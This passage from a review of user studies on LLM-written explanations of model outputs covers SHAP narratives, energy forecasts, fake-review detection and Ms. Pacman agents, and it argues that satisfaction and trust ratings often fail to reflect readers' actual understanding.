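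The placebo, an explanation of a different forecast, hardly changed accuracy but raised confidence nearly as much as the right explanation did. However, it was not empty in the sense used for the loan case, because the writing models had received the forecasting model's typical error and could include it in any explanation. That figure is equally true of every forecast, so part of the placebo could have been relevant to the question. An empty text would have been a cleaner control. Adding explanations only to the solved examples, and not to the forecast in question, left average confidence unchanged at 3.57 out of 5.

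The fifth task produced the clearest result. Lukassen and colleagues replaced the household's past consumption with abnormal values, very low in winter and very high in summer, and ran the forecasting model again. The new forecasts were unreliable, but the SHAP values correctly described how the model had produced them. Readers recognised 30% of these forecasts as unreliable without an explanation and 15% with one, a significant difference. If the explanations matched the SHAP values, as the researchers assume, faithful explanations made readers more likely to trust unreliable forecasts.

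The explanations led readers to answer "reliable" more often for every kind of forecast, which improved their scores slightly on normal inputs and lowered them on unusual ones. One possible cause is the prompt, which asked the writers to tell a lay user how much confidence to place in the forecast. In one example, for a normal week, GPT-4o gave the model's usual accuracy and told the reader that she could reasonably trust the prediction. The same statement would be misleading if conditions had changed so that the usual accuracy no longer applied.

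Lukassen and colleagues recommend placing a separate warning about unusual inputs before the explanation. The invented bank could have a program compare each applicant's file with the model's training data. If an applicant's debts were ten times larger than any in that data, the file would go to a loan officer, who would see the warning before reading a fluent explanation of the score.

### Convincing stories and what people understood

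Martens, Hinns and colleagues (2023), in *Tell Me a Story! Narrative-Driven XAI with Large Language Models*, surveyed people about "SHAPstories", short narratives that GPT-4 wrote from SHAP values. Over 90% of a general audience found them convincing. These people saw the story and a description of the input features, but not the SHAP values, so they could not tell whether the story was faithful to those values. The result shows that GPT-4 followed its instructions, which were to write a plausible, fluent story with a summary at the end. The researchers requested the summary partly because summaries can make a narrative more persuasive.

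A separate group of data scientists from the researchers' own network saw the SHAP values as well, and 83% said they were likely to use SHAPstories to communicate with a general audience. They judged whether the stories would be useful for other people, but nobody tested what they themselves had understood.

The comprehension result comes from another survey, in which lay people took the role of a bank employee. They answered four questions with a SHAPstory and the same four with a SHAP plot, each time about a different loan applicant. Three of the questions had known answers. These asked which sentence best summarised the reasons, how the decision would probably change if two features changed, and which statement matched the story or plot. People answered these three correctly significantly more often with the stories.

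This is much better evidence than the 90%, because people could get the questions wrong. It shows that lay readers learned more from prose than from a technical plot, but not how much they learned from the stories, since no group answered without an explanation. Two of the three scored questions are also mainly about what the story or plot contained. Only the question about changed features requires people to predict what the model would do. Since the data scientists did not answer these questions, the surveys cannot show whether lay people and experts formed the same beliefs.

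In *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations*, Naveed, Shajalal and colleagues (2026) started from readers' existing mental models, which are their own pictures of how something works. The researchers interviewed ten people about how they recognise fake product reviews. The interviewees trusted short, plain reviews that mentioned both good and bad points, and distrusted long or promotional ones. The researchers then instructed ChatGPT to classify reviews and explain the results using such cues. One explanation mentioned that a reviewer had bought the same product as a Christmas gift for a daughter and as a birthday gift for a son.

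In a comparison, 166 people rated these explanations against highlighted words, for six reviews. On a scale from −2 (highlighting much better) to +2 (text much better), the averages were:

| Quality | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Satisfaction | 1.33 |
| Ease of understanding | 1.31 |
| Trust | 1.22 |
| Help with the decision | 1.20 |
| Persuasiveness | 1.04 |
| Less mental effort | 0.83 |

People clearly preferred the text to the highlighted words. But the highlighted words came from a separate classifier, so the two explanations described different models. A reader could have understood both perfectly and still preferred the one whose reasons seemed more sensible. ChatGPT also classified all six reviews correctly, so the study could not show whether its explanations would persuade people to accept a wrong classification.

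Naveed and colleagues state that they did not design their prompt to reproduce the classifier's internal logic, and they did not assess faithfulness. They argue that faithfulness is neither necessary nor sufficient for helping people make sense of a decision. A faithful highlight does not help if nobody can interpret it, and their participants often found the highlighting arbitrary. They propose that explanations should be consistent with both the model and the evidence about the world, and that researchers should test for both.

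Their argument works better for reviews than for loans. A shopper wants to know whether a review is fake, and she can check the contradiction about the gifts by reading the review, whatever the classifier did. But a refused applicant wants to know what the bank's model did, and she can't learn that from her own file. An explanation based on her mental model of lending would probably mention a low income, which was the error in the faulty letter. Familiar cues can also be unreliable. One interviewee believed that fake reviews were long and polished until seeing the correct classifications.

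### What satisfaction and trust ratings are good for

Ratings are popular because they are easy to collect and need no right answers. To find out how well ratings reflect understanding, researchers have to measure both in the same people. Towers, Du and colleagues (2025) did this with 100 participants in *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*. They trained software agents to play the video game Ms. Pacman with one of four goals, such as eating dots or losing a life as fast as possible. Participants saw an explanation of an agent's behaviour and had to identify the agent's goal, which they would get right 25% of the time by guessing. Participants also rated, from 1 to 5, how well each type of explanation had helped them understand the goal.

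| Explanation | Goals identified | Rated understanding |
|---|---|---|
| Video of the agent in a similar situation | 53.0% | 3.56 |
| Forecast of the agent's future rewards | 34.9% | 3.01 |
| Description of its next action | 28.7% | 3.50 |
| Highlighted parts of the screen | 22.5% | 3.23 |

People did little better than chance with the description of the next action, yet they gave it almost the same rating as the video. The reward forecast came second for accuracy but last for understanding. People's confidence in single answers was no more reliable than these ratings. With the description, they were very confident 48 times but right in only 21% of those cases.

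The highlighted screens may even have created false beliefs. The most common answer for each of the four goals was wrong. Towers and colleagues suggest that the parts of the screen people thought mattered for a goal differed from those the agent's neural network relied on. Expertise made little difference in this study, since participants' knowledge of AI and of the game, together with their age, gender and education, accounted for only 22% of the variation in accuracy.

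Baer and colleagues found that people's ratings correlated with their accuracy only when the explanations were fully correct. Ratings would thus be informative about good explanations and uninformative about faulty ones, and a bank that reads its ratings does not know which kind it has. (This was an exploratory result, so it needs repeating.)

Different ratings may also measure the same overall impression. In the study of fake reviews, the correlation between satisfaction and ease of understanding was 0.99, and trust was almost as closely related to both. Naveed and colleagues attribute this to a halo effect, in which liking something overall raises every rating. Mental effort was the exception, with correlations between 0.21 and 0.35. Asking a reader whether she understood the reasons may therefore reveal only whether she liked the letter. The survey of 15 people about XstrAI's medical explanations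 may have the same problem.

A bank should want readers to trust a score when the file is sound and to doubt it when an entry is wrong, so trust ratings are useful only for cases where the right level of trust is known. The bank can also ask for a confidence rating with every answer and count the confident mistakes, because an applicant who is wrongly sure that her income was the problem will act on that belief, while one who is unsure may phone the bank.

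Ratings are still the right tool for questions about the reader's own experience, since only she can say whether the letter felt insulting, took too much effort or made her want to stop reading. Comments are useful too. Participants in the fake-review study found some explanations too long, and one asked for a short note beside each highlighted word. The bank can use such answers to improve a draft and then repeat the belief test, since friendlier wording may have changed what readers infer. If two letters leave readers with equally accurate beliefs, the bank can reasonably choose the one that satisfies readers more.
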